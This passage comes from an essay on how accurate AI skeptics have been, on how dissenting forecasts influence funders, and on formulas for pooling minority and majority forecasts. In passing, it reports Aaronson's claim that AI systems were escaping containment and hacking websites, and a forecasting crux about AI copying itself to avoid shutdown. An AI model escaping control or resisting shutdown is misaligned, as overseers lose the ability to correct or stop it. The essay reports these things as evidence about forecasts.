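He rates *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace. At that rate, an event the scenario places two years ahead would take 27 to 34 months. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* shows that some predictions were closer than others. OpenAI's revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion four months late, and AI sped up AI research less than predicted.

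### Gary Marcus's record

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and author, is probably the best-known skeptic of language models. In 2022 he predicted that making them bigger would eventually stop producing worthwhile gains and described AI as "hitting a wall". At the start of 2025 he reviewed his earlier forecasts and concluded that most had held up. For 2024 he had expected no major leap beyond GPT-4, little profit, no reliable fix for "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact), and limited use by companies. He judged all of these about right but qualified that judgment because of o3, which OpenAI had just announced. He also admitted being "flat out wrong about investors", who gave OpenAI far more money than he expected.

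The claim about scaling is harder to judge. If Marcus meant that size alone would not be enough, he has a good case, because developers also added other methods, such as training by trial and error and letting a model reason for longer before it answers. But Todd lists four sources of progress, including the original training on text, and says all of them have continued to work. Someone who took "hitting a wall" to mean that AI would soon stop improving would have been badly wrong.

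*Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* describes how Marcus published easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong, most of which GPT-3 solved. He then published 15 more that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 solved most of them. His observations about each model were correct, but he made the same mistake as Dreyfus did with the chess programs, treating one system's failures as limits on the next.

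He made 25 predictions for 2025 and sorted them by confidence, which makes them more useful than most commentary. The "high confidence" predictions that graders have checked did well. AGI did not arrive, and no system could do more than four of the ten difficult tasks he had listed. But in nine of the sixteen high-confidence predictions, he forecast that something would "continue", such as copyright lawsuits or errors in reasoning. These are similar to predicting no change, which was a hard rule to beat in the 2022 tournament.

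Marcus's riskier forecasts were less accurate. He thought, with medium confidence, that AI companies' valuations could start to fall in 2025. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in April to $500 billion in October. In November 2026, after a large fall in the stock market, Marcus (2026) wrote that the AI bubble "may finally have popped". If it has, he was right that valuations would fall but expected it too early, as the executives did with their products.

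*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, a much larger assessment by an online author called davegoldblatt, covers 2,218 testable claims from the 474 posts Marcus had published since May 2022. Claude and ChatGPT each graded the claims against evidence up to 2 March 2026, and davegoldblatt then reconciled the two sets of grades. Among claims that could be checked, Marcus was right more often than wrong, and he was most accurate when he pointed to a specific technical fault.

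This supports the view that Marcus is a careful critic of existing systems, but it isn't a track record in forecasting, because claims about a model's current mistakes are counted alongside claims about next year. Marcus averaged nearly five testable claims per post over four years, so he will have repeated himself, and each correct repetition can raise the total. He seldom gave probabilities, so the grades can't separate bold successes from safe ones. The two graders, Claude and ChatGPT, learned from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. The evidence also stops six months before the Navier–Stokes result.

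### The bet with Miles Brundage

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. Four are things an ordinary adult might manage, such as following the plot of a new film or mastering the basics of a new video game within hours. Others are expert work, such as writing legal briefs without inventing cases, or producing more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs. The hardest are books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel, all with little or no human involvement. The tenth is turning published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

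If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. At those odds, the bet is worthwhile for Brundage only if he is more than 91% sure of winning. Someone who gave AI an 85% chance of succeeding should take Marcus's side. The bet therefore tests Brundage's confidence but provides almost no evidence of Marcus's, as both men pointed out. Each promised to donate his own sum whatever happens, so the loser gives up only his choice of charity.

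Brundage needs AI to do eight of the ten tasks, so he would lose even if it did seven perfectly but failed at books, screenplays and discoveries. One reader objected that these three go well beyond what AGI requires, and that the terms favored Marcus. Another rule favors Brundage, because a task counts if AI could do it at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing, even if nobody has built the system.

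With thirteen months left, the task about proofs looks achievable. Claude and Alpöge wrote 17.4 million lines of Lean for the Riemann hypothesis, although putting your own argument into Lean is in some ways easier than translating a stranger's paper. The judges will want success on all 20 papers. The Nobel task is more open to argument, because the judges must decide how much help from a person counts as "little".

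### "Pure fantasy"

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted rapid AI progress in mathematics. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him as saying that year that world-class AI mathematicians were likely to emerge within a year. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd, who counts Schmidt among the few people who foresaw the recent results. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, so Marcus's remark was clearly wrong.

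In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were reading too much into it. He thought that current AI could not have done it alone, because Alpöge had guided the work for months. He also pointed to two mathematical tools that have no equivalent in biology or business: Lean and Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of checked mathematics that people had spent years writing. Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which was impressive but didn't lead to much else.

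His argument about checking is the strongest part. A computer can tell at once whether a formal proof is valid, so an AI can try many ideas and keep what works. In 2024 he predicted that such methods would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have. But the same reasoning should have made him more open to Schmidt's forecast, which was about mathematics. In his reply, he mentions the 2024 prediction but not the phrase "pure fantasy."

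Other parts of Marcus's argument are weaker. Alpöge agrees that he guided the early work, but his letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces, says Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and credits the model with a key step. Marcus wrote that, as far as he had heard, the proof contained no new techniques, but Alpöge's letter describes several ideas that he considered new. The comparison with Deep Blue is also strained, since Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude is a general model that people use for many other kinds of work. Marcus also repeated the claim that the proof was 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted this was a joke and put the length at about 60,000 pages, which is still far too long for anyone to read.

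Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts Marcus's premise but draws a more alarming conclusion. He expects the methods to work on anything one can definitely test, which he thinks includes making AI better at building AI. He and Marcus therefore disagree mainly about how much valuable work can be tested that way.

### Brooks, Chollet and Aaronson

Rodney Brooks, whose dated predictions about cars had mixed accuracy, also wrote in 2018 that the next big thing in AI would come no earlier than 2023 and that its key paper already existed. Language models became famous in 2023, and the paper behind them was published in June 2017. Brooks says he was lucky with the year and had no idea the big thing would be language models. He deserves some credit for judging the pace, since he correctly expected several years to pass between a research paper and public excitement.

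He complains that language models produce something that sounds like an answer, whether or not it is true. When he first used ChatGPT for programming, it gave him detailed instructions for software functions that did not exist, and apologized when he asked for the documentation. In 2025 he predicted that until 2036 the important work would be building mechanisms around the models to keep them under control, and that more training would not necessarily help. The prediction includes no number, so it is difficult to score.

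The Riemann proof fits well with Brooks's view that models need other mechanisms to check them. Lean is the kind he had in mind, because it rejects any step that merely sounds right. Brooks had also noticed real progress in coding assistants, which he called a "narrow use field". But a model combined with a checker produced a result that hardly anyone expected so soon, so the need for such mechanisms is not a reason to expect slow progress.

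Some doubters changed their minds before the mathematical results. François Chollet, who created a well-known test of general reasoning and had a reputation for deflating hype, told Patel that his timelines had become shorter. According to the newsletter Future Perfect, this was because researchers had made progress on what he considered the main obstacles, such as models' poor ability to recall and apply what they had learned. Because he had said which obstacles mattered, he could tell when researchers were overcoming them.

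The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a similar test that he and his colleagues set themselves twenty years earlier. They thought it wildly implausible that a superintelligent machine would take over the world without warning, and said they would worry once AI systems were escaping their containment, hacking websites, and solving major mathematical problems, even the Millennium ones. In September 2026 Aaronson wrote that these signs had arrived, that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes, and that he had been wrong. He was impatient with people who announce a new test each time AI passes the old one.

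In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at a dinner the night before the proof appeared asked him whether AI would need several more years to find one. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things anymore. AI has advanced most in his own field, and he concedes that the change is "wildly unevenly distributed", since he still unloads the dishwasher.

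He was also relying on memory and quotes no written forecast from 2006. The position he remembers had no date or probability, so nobody can work out how wrong it was. Seeing the warning signs also doesn't prove that what they were supposed to warn of will follow. But he and his colleagues had agreed on the signs before they knew the outcome, and he kept to that agreement.

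## How dissent reaches decision-makers or fails to

Skeptics have changed some decisions and not others, and their accuracy does not explain the difference. The researchers who met in Austin in 1984 were right to warn about expert systems, but companies kept investing. Many readers of *Perceptrons* drew far too broad a conclusion from it, and neural networks lost support for years. A doubt can change a decision only if someone voices it, others repeat and believe it, and a person with authority acts on it.

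### Speaking

Sociologists of expectations study how forecasts affect the present, whether or not they come true. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes Harro van Lente's view that a technological promise works like an unwritten contract. It attracts attention, guides research and justifies spending. On this view, a scientist who has accepted money because of a promise can't easily tell the public that it looks doubtful. Van Lente later helped propose a common framework for such studies in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006).

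Brown and Michael interviewed people involved in xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. In the early 1990s one British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. A researcher remembered heart surgeons talking as if everyone would get a pig's heart at fifty, and claimed never to have understood the optimism. A kidney surgeon admitted that he and many colleagues had not realized how long the work would take. These memories are weak evidence of what people thought at the time, because once a project has failed, it is easy to remember having doubted it.

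The interviewees disagreed about whether the same thing would happen with stem cells, which were then the new hope. The surgeon expected quick progress because he considered stem cells more natural than a pig's kidney in a human body. A biotechnology researcher expected stem cells to hit the "same brick walls" and blamed the hype on scientists' need for money.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie uses the term *certainty trough* for a general pattern in who doubts a technology. People who do the experiments are uncertain because they see what goes wrong, but those who use or promote the results are more certain. Uncertainty rises again among outsiders, such as competitors or people with moral objections. The pattern fits DARPA, where Robert Kahn was closer to the research than Robert Cooper and more reluctant to promise applications.

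Brown and Michael add that one person can be at two points on the curve. A scientist may be cautious in the laboratory and certain when raising money for a company. Funders therefore tend to meet researchers when the researchers express the least doubt.

Recent evidence from AI fits the trough less well. If the trough were deep, the computer scientists, industry staff and policy people on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel should have differed clearly, but the differences were about as many as chance would produce. Doubts based on close knowledge can also be wrong. Most AI researchers surveyed in 2024 expected AI to take decades to solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge and Claude proved in November 2026.

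Skeptics say speaking out has done them considerable harm. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus describes ridicule from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others, followed by hate mail from their admirers. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* mentions skeptics whose careers suffered severely. Both accounts come from critics of the industry, and neither shows how common such treatment is.

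Marcus is an emeritus professor who had sold a company to Uber, so he did not need a job in the field he was criticizing. Brooks had retired from MIT, and Lidsky remained a professor there after he gave up his fusion post. The well-known skeptics may be mostly people who could speak without risking their livelihoods. If so, the public record leaves out many junior researchers who had the same doubts but kept quiet because they needed their contracts renewed.

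Brown and Michael point out that entrepreneurs who promise too much can profit immediately from a rising share price, while investors, patients and governments are usually the ones harmed if the technology later fails.

### Being quoted

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested about 30,000 predictions by 300 experts, according to the economist John Kay. The experts did only slightly better than random guessing and worse than simple rules that extended existing trends. The questions had three possible outcomes, and Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that the experts barely beat a forecast that gave each outcome a 33% chance.

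Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes Tetlock's finding that experts "in demand" were more overconfident than colleagues who worked in obscurity. Kay goes further, writing that the most famous experts made the worst forecasts. The two claims are related because overconfidence worsens a forecaster's accuracy score. In a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock recalled that the best political experts had given Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning the presidency in 2016, while the most overconfident gave her 95% to 98%. When she lost, the first group's Brier score was 0.49 and the second's was at least 0.90, with higher scores being worse.

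Tetlock advised experts who want media attention not to be diffident. Journalists may choose confident people, or attention may make people more confident. Either way, the public hears from an unrepresentative sample of experts.

In Tetlock's research on political forecasts, style of thinking best separated good forecasters from bad ones. "Hedgehogs" apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes" use many small ones. Tetlock said in WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs had made more than their share of the most far-sighted predictions of the past fifty years, although their average accuracy was clearly worse than that of foxes. Someone who picks advisers by their most famous success will therefore tend to pick hedgehogs. This applies to both skeptics and enthusiasts, since "never" and "next year" make better headlines than "35% by 2035". The effect of fame may be larger or smaller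 in technology than in politics.

Skeptics who are quoted may not recognize their views in the coverage. In *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer on 5 December 2024, the journalist Casey Newton divided critics of AI into two camps. The first, mostly outside the industry, thought AI was "fake and sucks", while the second, mostly people who build or study AI, thought it was "real and dangerous". Newton sided with the second, citing ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and practical uses such as restoring a patient's lost voice as evidence that AI was real.

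Newton described the first camp, which he had come to associate with Marcus, as believing that superintelligence was unlikely to arrive soon, "if ever", and that language models would fail like earlier Silicon Valley follies. Marcus replied that he had always expected AGI to come, just not soon, and had told Newton so by email the day before. He expected language models to survive as one tool among several. He also thought they were already dangerous, because a system that gets facts wrong is still useful for propaganda.

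Newton correctly reported that Marcus did not expect powerful AI soon. Further down, his essay also said that Marcus expected it to arrive by some other method, so careful readers could have corrected their first impression. But Newton had merged doubts about the date and method with doubts about whether the technology was possible or useful at all. Marcus says the essay appeared two hours after he sent Newton his notes.

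The mistake matters because the two men wanted much the same policy. Newton worried that skepticism would make people complacent. Marcus wrote that even a 5% chance that he was wrong about language models was reason to start preparing immediately, since a global treaty tends to take a decade. A politician who knew Marcus only as the leader of the "fake and sucks" camp would not guess that he had given this advice.

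Marcus also objected that Newton had treated one man as representative of a field, and listed fifteen other critics whom the essay did not mention. Willison (2024) shared a reply from Benjamin Riley, who counted at least nine kinds of AI skeptic and put Willison among the "technical" ones, who enjoy finding out what the models can't do. Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, argued that AI was real but the hype was manufactured, a position that fits neither of Newton's camps.

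### Being believed

In 1969 the psychologist Serge Moscovici and two colleagues tested whether a minority could change a majority's answers. They recruited 172 women and seated them in groups of six, according to tutor2u. Two members of each group were secretly working for the experimenters. Everyone looked at 36 blue slides and named the color aloud. In some groups the two accomplices called every slide green, and in others they called 24 green and 12 blue.

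Coggle's *Conformity When the Answer is Ambiguous and Minority Influence to the Majority* reports that the real participants agreed with the consistent pair on 8.42% of trials, or about three slides in 36, and with the inconsistent pair on about 1%. People who judged such slides alone almost always called them blue. Majorities have a much stronger effect. When Solomon Asch had whole groups give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, students went along with it about a third of the time.

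Consistency made the minority more persuasive even though its claim about the blue slides was false. Good forecasters change their probabilities when the evidence changes, and an audience may mistake this for inconsistency. A skeptic who never changes position could therefore persuade more people than one who does, despite having a worse forecasting record.

Moscovici thought that minorities have a deeper effect than majorities, which often change only what people say aloud. When a slide disappears from a white screen, people see an afterimage whose color depends on the color they were looking at. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) asked participants about this afterimage and reported that a minority's answers changed it too, as if people had begun to see green. *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities* (Latane and Wolf, 1981) cites two later experiments that did not support Moscovici's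 distinction.

Latane and Wolf believed majorities and minorities influence people in the same way and differ only in strength. In their formula, the impact of *N* people is *sN*ᵗ, where *s* is the effect of one person and *t* is less than 1, so each additional person adds less than the one before. In one experiment, participants read one-word descriptions of a stranger and rated how much they would like that person, on a scale from −100 to 100. One description moved the rating by 22 points, and *t* was 0.49, so the effect grew roughly as the square root of the number of descriptions.

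By this formula, nine favorable descriptions would raise the rating by about 65 points. When descriptions conflicted, participants seemed to subtract the smaller effect from the larger, so one unfavorable description out of ten would cut the rise by a third, to about 43 points. A lone skeptic at a company meeting would probably have less influence, because the participants had no prior opinion of the stranger and their salaries did not depend on their ratings.

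A dissenter can also make it easier for others to disagree. When one other person in Asch's groups gave the right answer, students followed the majority 13% of the time instead of 33%. Conformity fell greatly even when the dissenter's answer was more wrong than the majority's. A skeptic with a poor forecast may therefore still help colleagues who have kept quiet, but have better reasons for doubt, to speak up.

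Organizations sometimes try to get this benefit by appointing a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the group's plan. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, describes two tests of the idea in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four discussed by computer how much money an injured person should get. Each participant favored a low sum and read what seemed to be the others' arguments, which the experimenters had written in advance. In some groups one member argued for a high sum out of apparent conviction, and in others a member made the same argument in identical words because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

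Participants then listed their thoughts. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides. A devil's advocate is meant to make people question their views, but participants who had faced one produced more arguments for what they already believed.

In the second experiment, one devil's advocate was known to agree with the position they were assigned to argue. Even then, only the sincere dissenter led participants to produce more solutions, and more creative ones, to a management problem. Nemeth suggests that people don't try to persuade someone who is playing a part, so they don't examine their own case. Both experiments measured thoughts and ideas, and neither showed that the groups forecast more accurately.

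Some forecasting panels handle disagreement with the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the mid-twentieth century. Experts give their forecasts separately. The organizer then shows everyone a summary and invites them to revise, often asking people with extreme answers to explain their reasoning, and the process repeats. RAND's 1964 forecasts, which did badly in Mullins's study, came from a Delphi panel.

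Suppose five experts predict that a technology will arrive in 2030, 2032, 2034, 2036 and 2060. If the last one sees a summary of the group's answers and moves to 2045, the median stays at 2034 but the range halves, from 30 years to 15. Readers of the final report will see more agreement. That is fair if a good argument changed the skeptic's mind, but the panel loses information if the skeptic moved only because they disliked being so far from everyone else.

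An experiment by Muzafer Sherif in the 1930s shows how easily people conform to a group's estimate. He put people in a dark room with a single point of light and asked how far it moved. It seemed to move because of small movements of their eyes. Alone, they gave very different answers. In groups of two or three who answered aloud, their estimates converged, and they kept to the group's answer when he tested them alone again. OpenTextBC's *Influencing and Conforming* reports that most denied that the others had influenced them. The light had never moved, so their agreement wasn't evidence that they were right. Delphi panelists usually don't know who gave which answer, which should weaken the pressure to conform but won't remove it.

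*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The project brought together eleven people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparable) by 2100 and eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. The participants read, wrote and argued for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

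The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, which reduced the ratio between them from 250 to about 167. Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the discussions. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why the gap persisted, since each side could summarize the other's arguments well.

The skeptics and the worried group also largely agreed about when AI would become powerful. Skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. But the worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Much of their apparent disagreement about danger was therefore about when this later change would happen.

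The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The skeptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds, so a skeptic may have to persuade several people at once to persuade any of them.

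### Being acted on

A critic's sincere belief is not enough to make decision-makers act. The Catholic Church abolished its traditional devil's advocate in 1983, but later invited a sincere critic, the writer Christopher Hitchens, to argue against making Mother Teresa a saint. Nemeth reports that the Church listened to him and decided his argument was irrelevant.

Technology funders have reacted to skeptics in very different ways.

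| Skeptic | Insider or outsider | Target of doubt | Audience | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Outsider | Symbolic AI | RAND, then general readers | None known |
| ALPAC, 1966 | Both | Useful machine translation soon | Agencies that had asked for advice | Government canceled funding |
| Lighthill, 1973 | Outsider | AI methods on large problems | Research council that had asked for a report | Britain stopped support at all but two universities |
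| Lidsky, 1983 | Insider | Affordable fusion power | Magazine readers | 5% budget cut, close to the existing trend |
| Austin panel, 1984 | Insiders | Inflated hopes for AI | Other researchers | Investment continued |
| Schwartz, 1987 | Official in charge | Expert systems | His own agency | DARPA ended two contracts |
| Watkins, 1991 | Energy secretary | Size of the fusion program | US government | Budget rose |
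| Brooks, 2018 | Outsider to the car industry | Dates for driverless cars | Blog readers | None known |
| Marcus, from 2022 | Outsider | Scaling of language models | Newsletter readers and journalists | Investors spent more |

Inside knowledge of a field made little difference to skeptics' influence. Lighthill came from outside AI and had a large effect, while Lidsky had worked on fusion for twenty years and had almost no traceable effect. A skeptic's audience seems to have mattered more. In the three cases where funding was clearly cut, the skeptic was either answering a funder's question or running the office that provided the money. Skeptics who addressed the public or their colleagues produced no clear funding cuts.

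One hypothesis is that funders act on doubt when it suits a budget decision they already want to make. The British case supports this, because Britain restored funding in the 1980s after Japan announced its computer plan, although nobody had found a general solution to the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had complained about. If his argument had been the main reason for the cuts, we would expect funders to have waited for an answer to it before restoring the money.

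Other cases fit less well. Schwartz was already a skeptic when he took over DARPA's computing office, so he was probably not looking for an excuse to save money. But his superiors may have chosen him with budgets in mind, and DARPA was also facing general cuts. RAND asked for Dreyfus's evaluation, but there is little sign that RAND changed its spending because of it. Watkins wanted a smaller program and didn't get one, even though he was a cabinet member.

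Another, simpler explanation for the pattern is that funders may act on doubts that answer their question, whether or not they were hoping for that answer. ALPAC told the agencies whether they were likely to get useful translations soon, which was what they needed to know. Dreyfus told his readers what kind of machine could be intelligent, and the Austin panelists asked for better science, but no official could base a budget decision on either.

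The table isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right. It has nine cases, all well known, and a case marked "none known" may still have had some influence. *Minority Influence*, a 2022 review, describes how majorities that adopt a minority's idea often forget who started it. An official could have picked up Lidsky's argument from a colleague without ever hearing his name.

A fair test of the budget hypothesis would start with every review, favorable or critical, that one funder commissioned over about twenty years, and with internal papers showing what the funder planned before each review arrived. Evidence that a funder with money and plans to expand cut a program after a critical review would count heavily against the hypothesis, as would evidence that a funder that wanted savings kept paying because the reviewers approved. If critical reviews led to cuts as often when budgets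 were growing as when they were shrinking, the hypothesis would be wrong.

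## How to combine a minority forecast with the majority's

A funder who takes a skeptic seriously still needs one number to plan with. Suppose nine forecasters give a technology a 40% chance of arriving by a certain date, and a tenth gives it 5%. The several ways of pooling these forecasts give the dissenter very different amounts of influence.

### Three formulas

The *median* is the middle forecast, which here is 40%. It would still be 40% if the dissenter had said 39% or 0.1%, or if three more people had joined the dissenter. This protects the group from cranks, but it also discards a lone dissenter's warning.

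The *linear pool* is the ordinary average. Nine forecasts of 40% and one of 5% average 36.5%.

The *logarithmic pool* averages log-odds instead. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A forecast of 40% has log-odds of −0.41, and one of 5% has log-odds of −2.94. The average log-odds of all ten forecasts is −0.66, which converts back to a probability of 34%.

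The log pool gives more influence to forecasts near 0% or 100% than the linear pool does. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of one expert who says 0.1% and another who says 50%. Their log pool is about 3%, while their linear pool is 25%. A forecast of exactly 0% makes the log pool 0% whatever everyone else thinks, so a single skeptic who writes "never" as 0% overrides the rest of the group.

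*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) argues that the right formula for combining forecasts depends on how the forecasts were made. The linear pool, a weighted average, is correct when only one of several models applies and nobody knows which. For example, if nine forecasters assume that a trend will continue and one dissenter assumes that the method behind it will fail, each of the two forecasts is weighted by the chance that its assumption is true. The log pool is correct when forecasters are repeating the same evidence.

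If two people started from the same probability and then found separate evidence, neither pool is right. Suppose both started at 50%, and the evidence brought one down to 40% and the other to 5%. They should then multiply their odds, which gives about 3%. This is lower than either forecast because each person has found a reason for doubt that the other lacks.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and does not know which to trust. The linear pool gives 5.5% and the log pool about 3.2%. The essay favors the linear pool. This choice agrees with Tammet and colleagues if exactly one of the experts is right.

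The log pool has an advantage when there are more than two possible outcomes. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a monster is hiding under one of three beds. If one person has looked under the first bed and another under the second, each gives the third bed a probability slightly below 50%. Their linear pool does the same, but the log pool correctly puts nearly all the probability on the third bed. Timelines can work the same way, since one engineer may know that a factory can't open before 2032 and another that the money runs out in 2036.

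### When nine people count as two

All of this assumes that the nine forecasts are independent, but the forecasters may have read the same paper or extended the same trend line. If they discussed the question first, as in a Delphi panel, group pressure may also have made their forecasts more alike.

Suppose each person's error has variance *s*², and the errors of any two people have correlation *r*. The average of *n* such forecasts has an error variance of

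*s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

The average of *k* independent forecasts has an error variance of *s*²/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voices:

*k* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Nine people count as nine when *r* = 0 and as one when *r* = 1. When *r* is about 0.44, they count as two, and adding people hardly helps, because even a thousand would count as fewer than 2.3.

If the nine count as two and the dissenter as one, the dissenter's share of the weight rises from a tenth to a third.

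| | Ten separate voices | Nine count as two |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 40% | 40% |
| Linear pool | 36.5% | 28% |
| Log pool | 34% | 22% |

All six numbers are below 50%, so someone who only needs to know whether arrival is more likely than not can use any of them. But a ministry that pays for a fallback plan whenever the chance of arrival is below 30% would pay only in the two cases where the dissenter has a third of the weight.

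The dissenter should get that one-third weight only if their errors are independent of the majority's. If their errors are as closely correlated with those of the other nine forecasters as the nine's errors are with each other, the best weight for the dissenter goes back to one tenth. Someone who uses the same trend line as everyone else but reads it more pessimistically should therefore get no extra weight.

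Nobody can calculate *r* for a technology that has not arrived, because nobody knows the errors yet. Past questions are an imperfect guide. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, expect forecasts to be highly correlated, but other researchers studying panels of professional experts found few whose errors were highly correlated. A group can at least ask its members for their reasons and count the distinct ones.

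### Weighting people by their record

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do better on calibration questions. Before the experts answer the real question, they answer about ten or more questions from their own field whose answers the organizer knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

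The method scores experts on their calibration and on how narrow their ranges are. Over twenty questions, the true value should fall below a well-calibrated expert's range about once and above it about once, with the other eighteen split evenly above and below the expert's medians. Narrower ranges score better because anyone can capture the true value with a range as wide as zero to a billion. The product of the two scores determines an expert's weight.

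*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 such studies with 530 experts. Cooke and his colleagues set the weights using about 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, mostly because they produced narrower ranges. Cooke was testing his own method, but the data are public. Some kind of check is clearly needed, since *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* (Colson and Cooke) found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

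Cooke and his colleagues also warn against averaging the ends of people's ranges. Suppose an enthusiast is 90% sure a technology will arrive between 2028 and 2030, and a skeptic is 90% sure it will arrive between 2058 and 2060. Averaging the ends gives 2043 to 2045, which both think very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities for each year keeps both possibilities.

For timelines, it is hard to find calibration questions that resemble the real one. A fusion skeptic may forecast next year's magnet tests well but still be bad at predicting the price of electricity in 2050. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had no clear link to views on long-run risks. Cooke's studies can't settle whether accuracy on calibration questions carries over to the real one either, because researchers can rarely test the method on anything except the calibration questions, according to *Cross validation for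 the classical model of structured expert judgment*.

Budescu and Chen instead measure how much each person improves the group's forecast. For every question a person answered, they calculate the group's score with and without that person, then average the differences. They weight people in proportion to this contribution, giving no weight to anyone who makes the group worse.

Suppose the nine and the dissenter had given the same forecasts, 40% and 5%, on an earlier question. If the event did not happen, the group's Brier score is 0.133 with the dissenter and 0.160 without, so the dissenter improved it by 0.027. If the event did happen, the dissenter made the score worse by 0.043. A forecaster who repeats what everyone else says changes the score by almost nothing in either case.

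Budescu and Chen tried this on volunteers who forecast 104 current events. Of the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions, 220 had made a positive contribution. Averaging only those people's forecasts, weighted by contribution, closed 28% of the gap between the plain average and a perfect score. Weighting all 420 by their own past accuracy did worse than the plain average. Budescu and Chen explain that nearly everyone scores well on some questions and badly on others, so individual accuracy is of little use for finding who knows something the rest don't. Being right when the crowd was wrong is a much clearer sign.

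This method seems to suit skeptics, but those who improve a group's forecasts on one subject may not improve them on another. When Budescu and Chen applied it to professional forecasts of the European economy, 27% of the forecasters improved the group's predictions of both inflation and growth, while 41% improved only one. If skill at forecasting inflation doesn't extend to growth, Brooks's dates for driverless taxis may be a poor reason to trust his views on language models.

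### What three quiet years show

A group can also use Bayes' rule to update its weights while it waits. It multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

Suppose a group gives even odds to two views, a doubter's that a technology has a 2% chance of arriving each year and another that the chance is 30%. The probability of three years without arrival is 0.98³, or 0.94, under the first view and 0.7³, or 0.34, under the second. If three years pass without arrival, the odds therefore move from 50:50 to about 73:27 in the doubter's favor, and the group's forecast for the coming year falls from 16% to 9.5%.

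If the technology arrives in the fourth year, the odds swing to about 15:85. Like the yearly Brier and log scores, the update favors the doubter each year until the technology arrives, so the doubter has the most influence just before being proved wrong. The update is still correct, because a technology with a 2% yearly chance usually does fail to arrive for three years, and the group would be foolish to ignore that.

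The problem is more likely to be the choice of views. Both of these assume that the yearly chance never changes. Suppose a third person expects 2% a year for three years and 30% a year after that, perhaps because a large machine will then be ready, and all three start with equal weight. Three years without an arrival do not distinguish this person from the constant doubter, so each ends up with about 42% of the weight. The group's forecast rises from 11% for the first year to 18% for the fourth, whereas the first group's forecast fell after the same three years.

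Before giving doubters credit for a period in which a technology did not arrive, a group should therefore check whether anyone expected it to arrive in that period. For example, if a fusion company promised a power plant for the early 2030s, three years without one don't count against the company in 2026.

### Answers more popular than people expect

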